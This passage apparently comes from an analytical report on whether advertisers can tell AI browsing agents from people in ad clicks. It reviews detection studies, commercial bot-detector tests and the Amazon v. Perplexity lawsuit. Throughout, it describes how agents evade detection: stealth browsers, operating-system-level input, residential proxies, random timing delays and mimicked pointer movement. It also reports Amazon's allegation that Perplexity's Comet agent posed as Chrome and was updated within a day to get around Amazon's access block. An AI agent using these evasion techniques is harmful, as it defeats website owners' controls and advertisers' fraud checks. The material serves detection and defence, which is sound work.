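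Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, warn that models are likely to perform poorly in practice if they rely on patterns that come from how the data was collected. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the classification of encrypted network traffic, a field closer to bot detection.

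The measurements that did best in the Munich study are vulnerable to this problem. Choudhary and colleagues had to convert the games' position readings into a form resembling browser events. They report a human average of about 15 movement events per second, far below the source's 240 readings per second, so the figure probably depends in part on how they did the conversion. Click length is also doubtful, because people dragging a shape hold the button down throughout the drag, unlike when they click a link.

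The distances don't match either. The researchers counted a sudden movement of more than 100 pixels as a jump, but 100 units is half the width of the games' grid. Capycap varied the size of the games on screen and never stored the original coordinates, so nobody can convert the grid units back into pixels.

Scrolling is perhaps the clearest example. The researchers name the absence of wheel events as a sign of automation, but the people playing the games didn't scroll either. In the data, the variation in scrolling speed is zero for people and blank for agents. The detector also received a column showing whether each value was present, and it could have used that column to tell people from agents without learning anything about how either behaves.

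Choudhary and colleagues recognised part of this problem. The people only moved and clicked, while the agents also typed, scrolled and moved between pages, so the detector might just have learned that visitors who type are agents. To check, they removed all the yes-or-no features and everything connected with typing, scrolling and the gaps between actions, leaving nine measurements of pointer movement, clicks and timing. The detector still caught every agent at all five levels, and its average F1 score across the three classes fell by only about 0.01.

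This check rules out the simplest shortcut, which is relying on typing or scrolling. The detector could still have relied on differences between the recording systems, because the nine remaining measurements include movement events per second, click length and pointer jumps. The researchers recommend repeating the study with people who do the same tasks as the agents.

Wang and colleagues had done that for FP-Agent, but their students and agents used different computers. A later analysis of their data shows how much this difference can matter. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the browser and connection properties of FP-Agent's visitors. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but 0.62 when they tested it only on computers missing from its training data.

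A separate problem is that Choudhary and colleagues simulated the bots instead of running real ones. They drew each bot's measurements at random from ranges based on earlier research, and about a third of the bots produced no mouse, scroll or keyboard activity. The first four detectors learned from these simulations where to draw the line between people and bots, so with other bots, more or fewer agents would have passed as human. The researchers say the choice of bots doesn't affect this share because the people and the agents were real, but those detectors still depended on the simulated bots. The 39.1% figure shows that detectors can mistake agents for people, but not how often commercial detectors do.

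### Input from outside the automation interface

The agents used Playwright at all five levels of imitation. The study excluded agents whose input reaches the browser through the computer's operating system, as input from a real mouse does. Choudhary and colleagues think such agents would probably evade their detector. They also expect it to work on other automation tools built on the same browser interface, but didn't test any.

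So the study shows, at most, that imitating the pointer's path isn't enough to avoid detection while the software leaves other traces. In theory, a detector couldn't tell an agent from a person if the agent matched people on everything the detector measures.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) covers some of the missing cases. Xu and Li recorded twelve people, several scripted bots and several agents choosing products, such as a USB drive, on the same shopping website. One bot posed as a person and used the computer's ordinary mouse and keyboard input. One agent worked from screenshots and controlled the desktop. Xu and Li trained four kinds of model on eight of the people and two of the three tasks, then tested them on the other four people and the remaining task. They repeated this with each task held out in turn.

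All four models labelled all 24 human test visits correctly, and none labelled any of the 576 automated visits as human. Their only errors were confusing bots with agents, which the random forest never did and the weakest model did 47 times.

This is better evidence than the Munich result because everyone did the same tasks on the same site and the detector was tested on people it hadn't seen in training. But the test was very small. Even if the 24 human visits were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 12% of human visits would flag none of them about one time in 20. The same bots and agents also appeared in both training and testing. People generally moved the pointer and scrolled more than the automated visitors, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an agent copied human movement closely.

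Nilforushan and colleagues tested that in November 2026 and found that imitating human movement got past published detectors, including FP-Agent, once the traces of the automation software were also gone. The timing between actions still differed from people's. Their result supports the Munich study's explanation of why the replays failed. It also makes the model's thinking time more important for detection. The Munich detector didn't need that signal, and a single ad click may not reveal it.

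## The Massachusetts study: traces in the network connection

A browser connects to a website before any script there can record the pointer's movements. When somebody clicks the accounting firm's ad, the firm's server receives the opening message of the connection and the browser's first request, even if the visitor leaves at once. A click tracker also receives both when the browser calls it in the background without running any scripts. If these traces could identify an agent, they would be better suited to checking ad clicks than records of typing or scrolling.

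Kang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested this on six agents. They published the study in June 2026 and revised it in November with newer models. Their classifier labelled every agent and every person correctly when given everything recorded during a visit. After only three requests, its average F1 score was just over 0.6.

### What a server can record

Opening a page usually takes several requests, one for the page itself and others for its scripts and images. Moving to another page starts a new group of requests. A server can time the gaps between requests without running a script, and those gaps include an agent's waits for its language model.

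To set up an encrypted connection, the browser first sends an unencrypted message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods it supports and some optional features. The list comes from the browser's encryption software, so it doesn't depend on who is browsing. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (Jarad and Bicakci, 2026) explains that simple scraping programs such as Scrapy stand out because they use different encryption software from browsers. Researchers often condense the message into a short code called JA4, which makes visitors easy to compare.

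Headers are lines of text sent with each request. They include the user-agent string, the user's preferred languages and the kind of content the browser is asking for. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* recommends treating a missing language header as a strong sign of automation, since ordinary browsers normally send one.

Behaviour on the page, by contrast, takes a script to record.

### A header that names the wrong browser

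AutoGen, an open-source agent framework from Microsoft, often sent headers that contradicted each other. Its user-agent string usually named Microsoft's Edge browser. Browsers built on the same code as Chrome also send their name in a second header, Sec-CH-UA, which in AutoGen's case named HeadlessChrome, a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window. The two headers disagreed in 93% of AutoGen's requests, whereas a real copy of Edge would name Edge in both. A detector can notice this mismatch from a single request, as with the impossible iPhones in *FP-Inconsistent*, but here it doesn't need a script.

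One header in a web request is meant to show where the request came from. The value "none" means that no web page triggered the request, for example because the user typed the address, so it makes no sense for an image embedded in a page. Kang and colleagues found impossible combinations of this kind in 89% of Browser Use's requests and in none from the other five agents.

One of their rules is too strict, however. It requires every request for a new page to carry a header marking it as the user's own action, but browsers omit this header when a script opens the page. A person could therefore break the rule if a script redirects them after they click an ad.

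### Six agents, 30 people and three crawlers

The researchers built a website with five scenarios spread over seven pages:

- an email form with a submit button, in three versions, not all of which worked
- a scrolling text with a button at the bottom that revealed a counterargument
- a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel
- a quiz in which the labels in the page's code didn't match the answers on the buttons
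- a button whose confirmation appeared after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds.

AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. The other three agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used those companies' own models. Each agent made 30 visits, with instructions to open the seven pages in order and do one natural thing on each. Thirty volunteers followed the same instructions. Three conventional crawlers (Heritrix, Nutch and Scrapy) also made 30 visits each, following links in their usual way. That gave ten classes of visitor and 300 visits.

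To test the classifier, the researchers held out one visit from each class, trained it on the other 29, and repeated this until every visit had been held out once. The table gives the F1 score for each kind of visitor when the classifier had only one type of evidence.

| Visitor | Request timing | Opening message and connection settings | Headers | Behaviour on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
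| Browser Use | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Claude | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Skyvern | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Crawlers | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The crawlers were easy to recognise from the connection alone. They didn't use browsers, and they communicated in older versions of the web's protocol. They also ran no scripts, so they left no behaviour to record, and the researchers excluded them from the test that combined all the evidence. The 100% accuracy therefore covers 210 visits by agents and people. (The paper's abstract gives 97%, apparently a figure from the earlier version.)

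### Three agents that looked alike

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical opening messages and headers. All three used headless Chrome and sent no language header. The classifier didn't identify a single Gemini visit correctly from either the opening messages or the headers. Small differences in how the three typed and moved the pointer on the page separated them perfectly. Timing also separated them fairly well, but only over a whole visit.

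Kang and colleagues suggest that the three agents may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that the researchers ran them in similar browsers, since Anthropic and Google offer these agents as tools for developers, who normally supply the browser. ChatGPT's connection doesn't always resemble the others'. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested OpenAI's cloud-based ChatGPT Agent early that year. Its opening message differed from that of every other tool they tried, and their classifier recognised the agent every time from that message alone.

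The scores for people matter more to an advertiser, but those based on the connection and headers are hard to trust. All 30 volunteers used the researchers' laptop, which kept the volunteers' network addresses out of the logs but meant the classifier could recognise a person just by recognising that laptop.

The researchers partly addressed this by removing features that could identify a particular machine or browser. The score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 with connection data and from 0.95 to 0.94 with headers. But their list of removed features doesn't include the order in which the browser offers its encryption methods. In Chrome, that order depends on whether the processor has built-in support for a method called AES, so it can still identify a type of computer. Request timing, which depends less on the laptop, was worst at recognising people.

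The test website also contributed to the perfect behavioural score. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last scenario in all 30 of their visits, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened. Among the agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that was hidden until the pointer reached its panel. An ad click does not provide these clues. Thirty people is also a small sample, since a detector that wrongly flags one person in ten would still have about a 4% chance of labelling all 30 correctly (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

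### What three requests are worth

The result after three requests better matches an ad click, because a browser can easily make three requests while loading one landing page. At that stage, detection depended mostly on the opening message and headers. Timing alone scored about 0.3 because there were too few gaps between requests to measure.

The score of just over 0.6 is the average of the F1 scores for each kind of visitor. As with FP-Agent's scores, some of the errors probably came from mistaking one agent for another, so the average doesn't measure the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The shared laptop may also have made people look easier to recognise than they are.

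Timing became useful later in the visit, and over whole visits it identified the visitor correctly 86% of the time. ChatGPT sent requests in bursts with long pauses between them, and seven of its 30 visits took around 700 seconds. Claude and Gemini both had regular timing, but Claude was quick and Gemini was slow. AutoGen left the longest gaps between actions on a page, probably because it calls its language model before each one.

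These rhythms depend on both the model and the software around it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models browse Wikipedia and Amazon through the same software, then trained a classifier to identify the model in control. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 for the most recognisable model. The variation in the gaps between actions and the time before the agent's first action were among the most useful measurements. When the researchers changed the software that connected the models to the browser, the classifier did little better than guessing.

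Random delays between actions also made the models much harder to identify, until Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the classifier on visits with delays. A single click could provide only one timing measurement, the time to the first action. But their study included no people, so it doesn't show whether this pause distinguishes an agent from a person who stops to read.

### Did the agents' pointers move?

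FP-Agent's test website recorded an agent's pointer only when it clicked, by which point it was already at the target. Yet Kang and colleagues report pointer paths of more than 150 pixels for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on the email form. They report much shorter paths for Skyvern and, on most pages, for AutoGen.

The two studies may have recorded the same behaviour and measured it differently. The Massachusetts figure is the total length of the path. Suppose an agent clicks on the email field and then on a button 120 pixels to the right and 90 pixels lower. Even if the pointer jumps, the distance between the two recorded positions is

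√(120² + 90²) = 150 pixels

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, looked at the series of positions leading up to each click, and by that measure the pointer in this example didn't travel. Path length can't distinguish a jump from a smooth movement without the number of positions recorded along the way.

The studies also tested different agents. FP-Agent tested the Claude for Chrome extension, whereas the Massachusetts researchers used Anthropic's tool for developers and a later version of ChatGPT. They attribute the longer paths to agents that work from screenshots and use the mouse much as a person would. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ChatGPT Agent in the FP-Agent study also relied mainly on screenshots, but its pointer jumped. Until somebody tests the same agents with both measures, an ad company can't assume that every agent's pointer will jump, or that the longer paths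 were humanlike.

### A local agent on a home connection

The Massachusetts sample doesn't appear to have included an agent working in its user's everyday browser. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all used headless Chrome, which people don't ordinarily browse with, and the paper doesn't describe any of the other three as running in a person's own browser. Kang and colleagues argue that the opening message is the hardest trace to forge, because forging it requires altering the browser's encryption software. A local agent doesn't need to forge it, because the user's real browser sends the message.

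Fayolle and colleagues did test such agents, running Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in the Chrome browser on their own two laptops. They also visited the same websites by hand from those laptops. Human visits with Chrome produced three different JA4 codes, partly because a browser's opening message changes when it resumes an earlier connection. Claude for Chrome produced the same three. OpenClaw produced two of them, and could be told apart from a person only when it fetched a page with a Python program instead of the browser.

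Their classifier had to tell people, automation tools and agents apart. The table shows how often it was right with each type of evidence.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opening message | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Both | 81% |
| Browser data | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

Using the opening message and network address together, the classifier identified every cloud agent but still confused local tools with one another and with people. A home network address doesn't prove that an agent is local, because the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern sent their visits through residential proxies, which are home connections that pass on other people's traffic. An address-checking service linked only 1–2% of those visits to data centres, compared with 88% for ChatGPT Agent.

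Adding browser data separated the local agents from people almost perfectly, even on the same laptops, a comparison FP-Agent's design didn't allow. But the human data came from 40 visits, and the browser data included the window size, battery state and amount of storage in use. These can change between sessions whether or not an agent is involved, so the classifier may have learned to recognise particular sessions. Collecting most of this data requires a script. The accounting firm can run one on its landing page, but a click tracker that receives only a connection and headers would have little to distinguish Claude for Chrome from its user.

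## How commercial detection tools did in outside tests

Most advertisers rely on the ad company's filters or pay a verification company to check whether their ads reached people, rather than building their own classifiers. Two tests suggest that products of this kind miss a lot of automated traffic. In 2025 Adalytics, an advertising analytics company, traced ads that had gone to web crawlers, including one that openly identified itself. In autumn 2026 Resemble AI, which sells AI detection software, reported that six bot-detection tools caught at most 14.8% of disguised AI agents. Neither test covered ad clicks or included a false alarm rate.

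### Ads in the crawlers' own recordings

Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* draws only on pages that three crawlers recorded, so every ad in the data was served to a bot. None of the crawlers exists to commit fraud.

| Crawler | Purpose | Identifies itself as a bot? | Where it connects from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Tracks how websites are built | Yes | Google's data centres |
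| An unnamed company's crawler | Various harmless purposes | No | Data centres and home connections |
| URLScan.io | Checks suspicious web pages | Not always | Data centres, VPNs and home connections |

HTTP Archive should be the easiest to catch because its user-agent string contains "PTST", which has been on the advertising industry's list of known bots since 2013.

The crawlers saved the code of the ads they received, and Adalytics used it to identify the companies that had handled each one. In June 2023, for example, URLScan.io's crawler opened msn.com and received a recruitment ad for the US Navy. The ad's code included the names of the companies that had bought and sold the space, and an encoded label, "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which suggests that the Navy was paying for DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance service. The exchange that sold the space had announced that HUMAN Security's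 technology protected everything it sold.

Adalytics found ads from thousands of brands in the recordings, going back at least five years. Some of its clients had been spending millions of dollars a year to avoid bots, yet judging by their logs and invoices, they had apparently paid for ads shown to bots that openly identified themselves as bots.

A detector can correctly flag a bot that still gets shown an ad, because the company placing the ad may ignore the warning. Adalytics had more direct evidence about a third verification company, Integral Ad Science (IAS). IAS sells website owners a tool that labels each page view as valid (human) or invalid, and the crawlers had recorded these labels. The tool labelled 17% of page views by declared bots as valid, and 77% of those by undeclared bots. It gave some page views both labels.

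An earlier test also found a low detection rate for undeclared bots. Adalytics cites a 2016 experiment in which fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought a website and paid for botnet traffic to it. Dhar reported that IAS recognised 17% of the visits.

Adalytics' data included no people, so it can't be used to measure how often IAS mistakes a person for a bot. The crawlers were scripted bots, and Adalytics counted the ads they received, not clicks.

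### Filtering before the sale and after it

Many display ads are sold in an automated auction while the page loads. An exchange offers the website's ad space, and buying platforms bid for it on behalf of advertisers. Pre-bid filtering means checking the visitor before placing a bid. The alternative is to show the ad, examine the visit afterwards and remove it from the count if it was invalid.

Suppose the accounting firm wants to advertise on a website where 50 of every 1,000 page views come from bots. If a perfect filter ran before purchase, the firm would buy ads only on the 950 human views. If the filter ran after purchase instead, the bots would still receive 50 ads, but the firm's report would mark those views as invalid and the other 950 as valid. An outsider who looked only at the bots' recordings would see those 50 ads and might conclude that the filter had failed.

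This was the main objection in the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), published that April in reply to Adalytics. The Council requires accredited companies to remove general invalid traffic after the ad has run. It does not require them to filter it before purchase, and in its standard it advises caution about doing so. If a bot stops receiving ads, its operator can tell that it was detected and can try variations until one gets through. Filtering before purchase can also hide the problem from advertisers, so the firm in the example would never learn that the website attracts bots.

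According to the Media Rating Council, HUMAN and DoubleVerify supply warnings or lists of suspicious addresses and devices, but the exchange or buying platform decides whether to use them. DoubleVerify can block an ad after it has been bought, but only if its client has turned that on. Some companies deliberately let the ad run after marking the visitor as invalid, to avoid revealing that they detected the bot. The Council thought this might account for a large majority of what Adalytics had found.

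That is a good answer to the Navy example, but it doesn't explain IAS's labels, which were wrong whatever happened to the ad afterwards. The Council's response on the labels was that it had never audited IAS's tool for website owners. It had accredited IAS only for removing invalid traffic after purchase, while HUMAN and DoubleVerify were also accredited for detecting it before purchase. IAS planned to submit its own pre-bid detection for audit in 2025. The rates of 83% and 23% therefore come from an unaudited product, and IAS may have corrected some of the labels before producing its final counts.

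The Council's audits check that accredited companies apply the list of known bots, including the entry for HTTP Archive. But the Council had not tested Adalytics' individual examples, and it urged the companies to tell clients how they had classified them. It also has no insight into billing, so its reply doesn't settle whether the advertisers paid for the ads shown to bots, which is what Adalytics' clients had complained about. The Council conceded that "a material amount" of sophisticated invalid traffic, which includes bots posing as people, very likely goes undetected.

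The Council also noted that Adalytics competes with many of the companies it writes about. That is a reason to treat its interpretation with care, but others can check the examples because HTTP Archive and URLScan.io publish their recordings.

Filtering before purchase has a further weakness against an AI agent's clicks, because the check takes place before the ad is on the page and there is no pointer path to the ad yet. HUMAN has said that it usually answers within 10 milliseconds. The exchange may send the buyer the visitor's IP address and user-agent string, which the industry's protocol recommends but doesn't require. A local agent normally has the same address and string as its user. The click happens after the purchase, so only a company that examines the visit afterwards can remove it. That company can also use what scripts recorded on the page and in the ad.

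### Resemble AI's test of disguised agents

On 29 October 2026, Resemble AI released RAD-S1, a detector that classifies visitors mainly by how they move the pointer, click, scroll and type. The company compared it with six widely used bot-detection tools on eight website set-ups. *Resemble AI launches tool to spot agents on websites* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the test used agents designed to hide their automation. Some ran in stealth browsers, which disguise traces of automation software, and others took over what Resemble called a clean browser session. RAD-S1 identified at least 98.8% of the agents, while the other tools identified between 3.1% and 14.8%.

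Resemble named the six tools and broke the results down by type of disguise. But it did not publish the number of visits, the list of agents or the false alarm rate, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*.

The precision of the 98.8% figure depends on the number of visits. If RAD-S1 caught 82 of 83 agents, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 93.5%. If it caught 988 of 1,000, the lower limit would be about 97.9%. (Both limits use 95% confidence and assume independent visits.) Even the smaller sample would leave RAD-S1 far ahead of the other tools, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But a thousand visits by one agent in one stealth browser would give little idea of how well RAD-S1 detects other agents or browsers. Without a list of the agents, nobody outside the company can check whether RAD-S1 had been trained on them, as FP-Agent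 had been on the seven agents in its main test.

The missing false alarm rate matters more. Many detectors give each visitor a score and flag visitors who score above a cutoff that someone has to choose. This table uses invented numbers to show one detector at three cutoffs.

| Flag visitors who score above | Agents flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 70% | 3% |
| 20 | 99% | 25% |

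The detector would look like the best of the six tools in Resemble's test at its strictest setting and like RAD-S1 at its loosest. A bank that doesn't want to lock out customers might well prefer the strictest setting. Resemble may have used sensible settings for every tool, but a fair comparison would give each tool's detection rate at the same false alarm rate.

Resemble also sells the winning product, RAD-S1, which is free for the first million sessions and then costs $1 per 1,000. At that rate, the accounting firm would pay a tenth of a cent to check a $10 click, so the price is no obstacle if the detector works.

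As the seller that designed the test, Resemble also chose what kind of agent the tools had to catch. *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Resemble's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, who divided agents into three groups. Declared agents identify themselves, undeclared agents don't but leave the usual traces of automation software, and disguised agents change their identity or fingerprint. He called disguised agents "nearly impossible to detect" with traditional tools that rely on fingerprints. Resemble's published comparison covers disguised agents, so by his account those tools were bound to do badly. The comparison doesn't show how they would do on the agents in ChatGPT Atlas or Claude for Chrome, which many customers might use without disguise.

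The finding that older tools miss many agents is still plausible. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, two free Cloudflare settings fully blocked only one agent in seven. The security company cside reports that traditional tools missed agents in 81 of 100 tests it ran, though it too sells an alternative. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five products, including Roundtable's own. The test used a form for writing reviews, and filling one in leaves much more evidence than clicking an ad.

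### Sellers who publish more

Online survey companies have the same problem, since an agent can fill in a questionnaire to collect the fee, and some of them disclose more about their tests. CloudResearch says its test included more than 1,000 completed surveys, over 500 of them by AI agents. Prolific, which recruits people for studies, reports a precision of 98.7% and a false alarm rate of 0.6% for one of its checks, and says a newer check caught all five agents it was tested on. These figures also come from sellers, and a survey gives a detector several minutes of answers to analyze. But they show that a company can publish a false alarm rate without revealing how its detector works.

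The most useful disclosure for advertisers comes from Akamai, which delivers and protects websites. It examined the people its own experimental model had wrongly flagged as agents and found that they tended to open a page, click one link and leave. Akamai considers these mistakes understandable, because such visits are as sparse and direct as an agent's, and expects that more training could reduce them.

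A person who clicks on a search ad often behaves this way. In Latifzadeh and colleagues' experiment, nearly all visits to a results page needed only one click. A detector could therefore have a low false alarm rate across a whole website but a much higher one for ad clicks, which an average over all visits would hide.

### What an advertiser should ask for

Before relying on a detector to check its ad bills, the accounting firm would need to see it tested on clicks known to come from people and clicks known to come from agents. The agents should include some that the detector wasn't trained on, and some running locally on the same computers the people use. The people should include those whom earlier tests suggest a detector might misclassify, such as people who use privacy tools or navigate with a keyboard or touchscreen.

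Testers should label each click separately. Cloudflare reports in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that behaviour often shifts from human to agentic and back within one visit. A user might search for accountants, let an agent open several ads and then take over to fill in a contact form. If the tester labels the whole visit "agent", a detector that correctly recognises the person at the end will appear to be wrong.

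The firm should also ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting, with the number of clicks behind each. Rare false alarms take a large sample to measure. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on *n* independent human clicks. To conclude with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 1%, the tester needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

To show that a tool misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of human clicks, the tester would need it to classify 2,995 independent human clicks without a mistake. Repeated clicks by the same few people wouldn't count as independent.

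Finally, the test has to use ad clicks, and the detector should receive only the data it would have in practice.

The firm could run a small test of a landing-page tool by having staff and AI agents follow separate links to the page. It couldn't test Google's filters this way, because Google wouldn't reveal which test clicks it had judged invalid.

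## Amazon v. Perplexity and agents that identify themselves

Companies that sell ads rarely explain how they recognise a particular agent. Amazon, which sells ads in its online store, gave a partial account when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the shopping agent in the Comet browser. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself, so the case shows what a company with many engineers had to do to detect it anyway.

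### How Amazon says it recognised Comet

Comet's agent runs locally, sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that it identify its agents (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). The complaint that Amazon filed four days later added that the agent sent the same user-agent string as Chrome, according to passages quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Amazon said its software engineers and other skilled employees had spent "significant time" analysing network traffic and browser data to separate Comet's fingerprint from ordinary customer activity.

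Those passages don't list the properties that distinguished Comet or give detection and false alarm rates. Amazon's task was also easier than judging an unknown visitor's click, because Amazon knew which product it was looking for and its engineers could have installed Comet to see what traces it left.

Even if Comet had put its own name in every request, Amazon would not have known whether the agent or a person was clicking, because people can also shop in Comet by hand. Amazon wanted the agent's actions to be labelled, and claimed in its complaint that other browsers with agents did this with separate user-agent strings. Wang and colleagues reported findings in 2026 that suggest otherwise, since local agents could not be distinguished from people by that string.

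A browser can send Chrome's user-agent string without intending to deceive. Educated Guesswork points out that Vivaldi mostly sends it and Brave often does, because some websites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise. Comet, Vivaldi and Brave all use the same underlying code as Chrome. So Amazon may be right about what Comet sent, but whether that was a "disguise" is open to dispute.

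### A restriction that lasted a day

According to Amazon, the conflict began in November 2024, when it objected to an earlier Perplexity feature that bought products through accounts Perplexity managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to keep agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. On 4 August 2025, after noticing Comet's agent, Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief business officer, who allegedly denied that Comet was "agentic".

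On 19 August Amazon restricted the agent's access to customer accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet designed to get around the restriction, and that the agent was then back in customers' accounts. In September Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. According to the complaint, he did not deny that the agent was using the store without identifying itself.

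If that account is accurate, Amazon could recognise enough of Comet's traffic to restrict it, until a single software update made the restriction ineffective. Kaba wrote that Amazon then had to trace the agent and build defences again. An ad company that relies on fingerprints would face the same problem with every agent whose developer releases updates, even if the developer wasn't trying to hide anything.

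Perplexity replied in a blog post, "Bullying is Not Innovation", that Comet stored customers' login details only on their own devices, and accused Amazon of restricting users' rights so that it could sell more ads. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity also called Amazon's demand a threat to user choice and the future of AI assistants. In these replies, Perplexity disputed Amazon's right to keep the agent out more than its description of the user-agent string. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) lists among the background facts that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

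### The ads an agent loads

Kaba's letter didn't mention advertising, but the complaint did. Amazon said its advertisers pay for ads shown to people, so when an agent loads ads, Amazon must "detect and filter out these non-human impressions before billing advertisers". An impression is one showing of an ad.

PPC Land also writes that Comet's agent doesn't display sponsored products, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint. The page loads in the user's browser before the agent takes a screenshot, so the ads would normally load too, and if they didn't, Amazon would have nothing to filter.

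Amazon evidently treats these impressions as invalid, but the quoted passages don't give the number it removed or missed, and they don't cover clicks. Sellers pay for each click on Amazon's sponsored product listings, so if the filters miss an agent's click, the seller pays for it.

Amazon also had a legal reason to stress its costs, because the federal law it relied on requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon claimed economic and technological damages "well in excess of $260,000", and Rijo reports that Amazon met this requirement in the district court. That supports Amazon's claim that the agent cost it money, but gives little information about how well the filtering worked.

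### From the injunction to the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that Chesney thought Amazon was likely to win but considered it a close question.

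The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days so Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold. The court did so in the week the injunction would have started, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon asked for a new hearing, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Both courts were deciding whether Amazon was likely to win, and neither held a trial on whether Perplexity had disguised its agent or deliberately got around the restriction.

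### Why the court said the user was the visitor

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit therefore had to decide who accessed Amazon's computers when Comet's agent shopped on its site.

Only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's own expert had conceded that Perplexity's computers sent Amazon no direct requests. Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, but the judges held that this didn't amount to entering Amazon's servers. The agent couldn't be accessing them either, because "whoever" means a person and the agent is a tool, so that left the user as the one accessing them.

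The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. Amazon's second claim, under a similar California law, failed for the same reason as the first.

Earlier cases didn't settle the matter. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook objected. In another case, a district court declined to extend the hacking law to a browser extension that collected data already sent to the user's computer. Comet's agent was more active than the extension, but Perplexity's servers didn't contact Amazon's, and Ropes & Gray writes that the court in Perplexity's case found this decisive.

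Perplexity had argued that it isn't visiting Amazon when someone shops there through Comet, just as Apple isn't when someone uses Safari. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* quotes the comparison. Amazon's best reply was that Safari doesn't choose where to shop. In its request for a new hearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon gave the example of a user who types only "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's system may direct the agent to Amazon, log in with the user's stored details and click through the pages.

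At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer also argued that the shopping stops if somebody cuts the connection to Perplexity, so the user can't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could ship a smaller language model that ran on the user's computer. The shopping would then continue without the connection, and Amazon would probably be no happier. But the essay also cautions that a request from the user's computer isn't necessarily one the user asked for, because a company could send its browser commands that had nothing to do with the user's instructions.

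### What the ruling leaves open for advertisers

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the facts before it. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The ruling doesn't settle whether an advertiser has to pay for an agent's click. A website could cite it to argue that the user made the visit, so the click should count. But whether an advertiser pays for a customer's visit or attention depends on its contract and the industry's rules, and the court didn't need to decide that question.

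The ruling also doesn't stop Amazon from requiring agents to identify themselves. The court wrote in a footnote that the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, which are a contract with its users. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law blogger Eric Goldman asks where this leaves those users, since the court said they were the ones accessing the store. Amazon might be able to bring claims against them, but that would be an awkward way to find agents because the users are its own customers.

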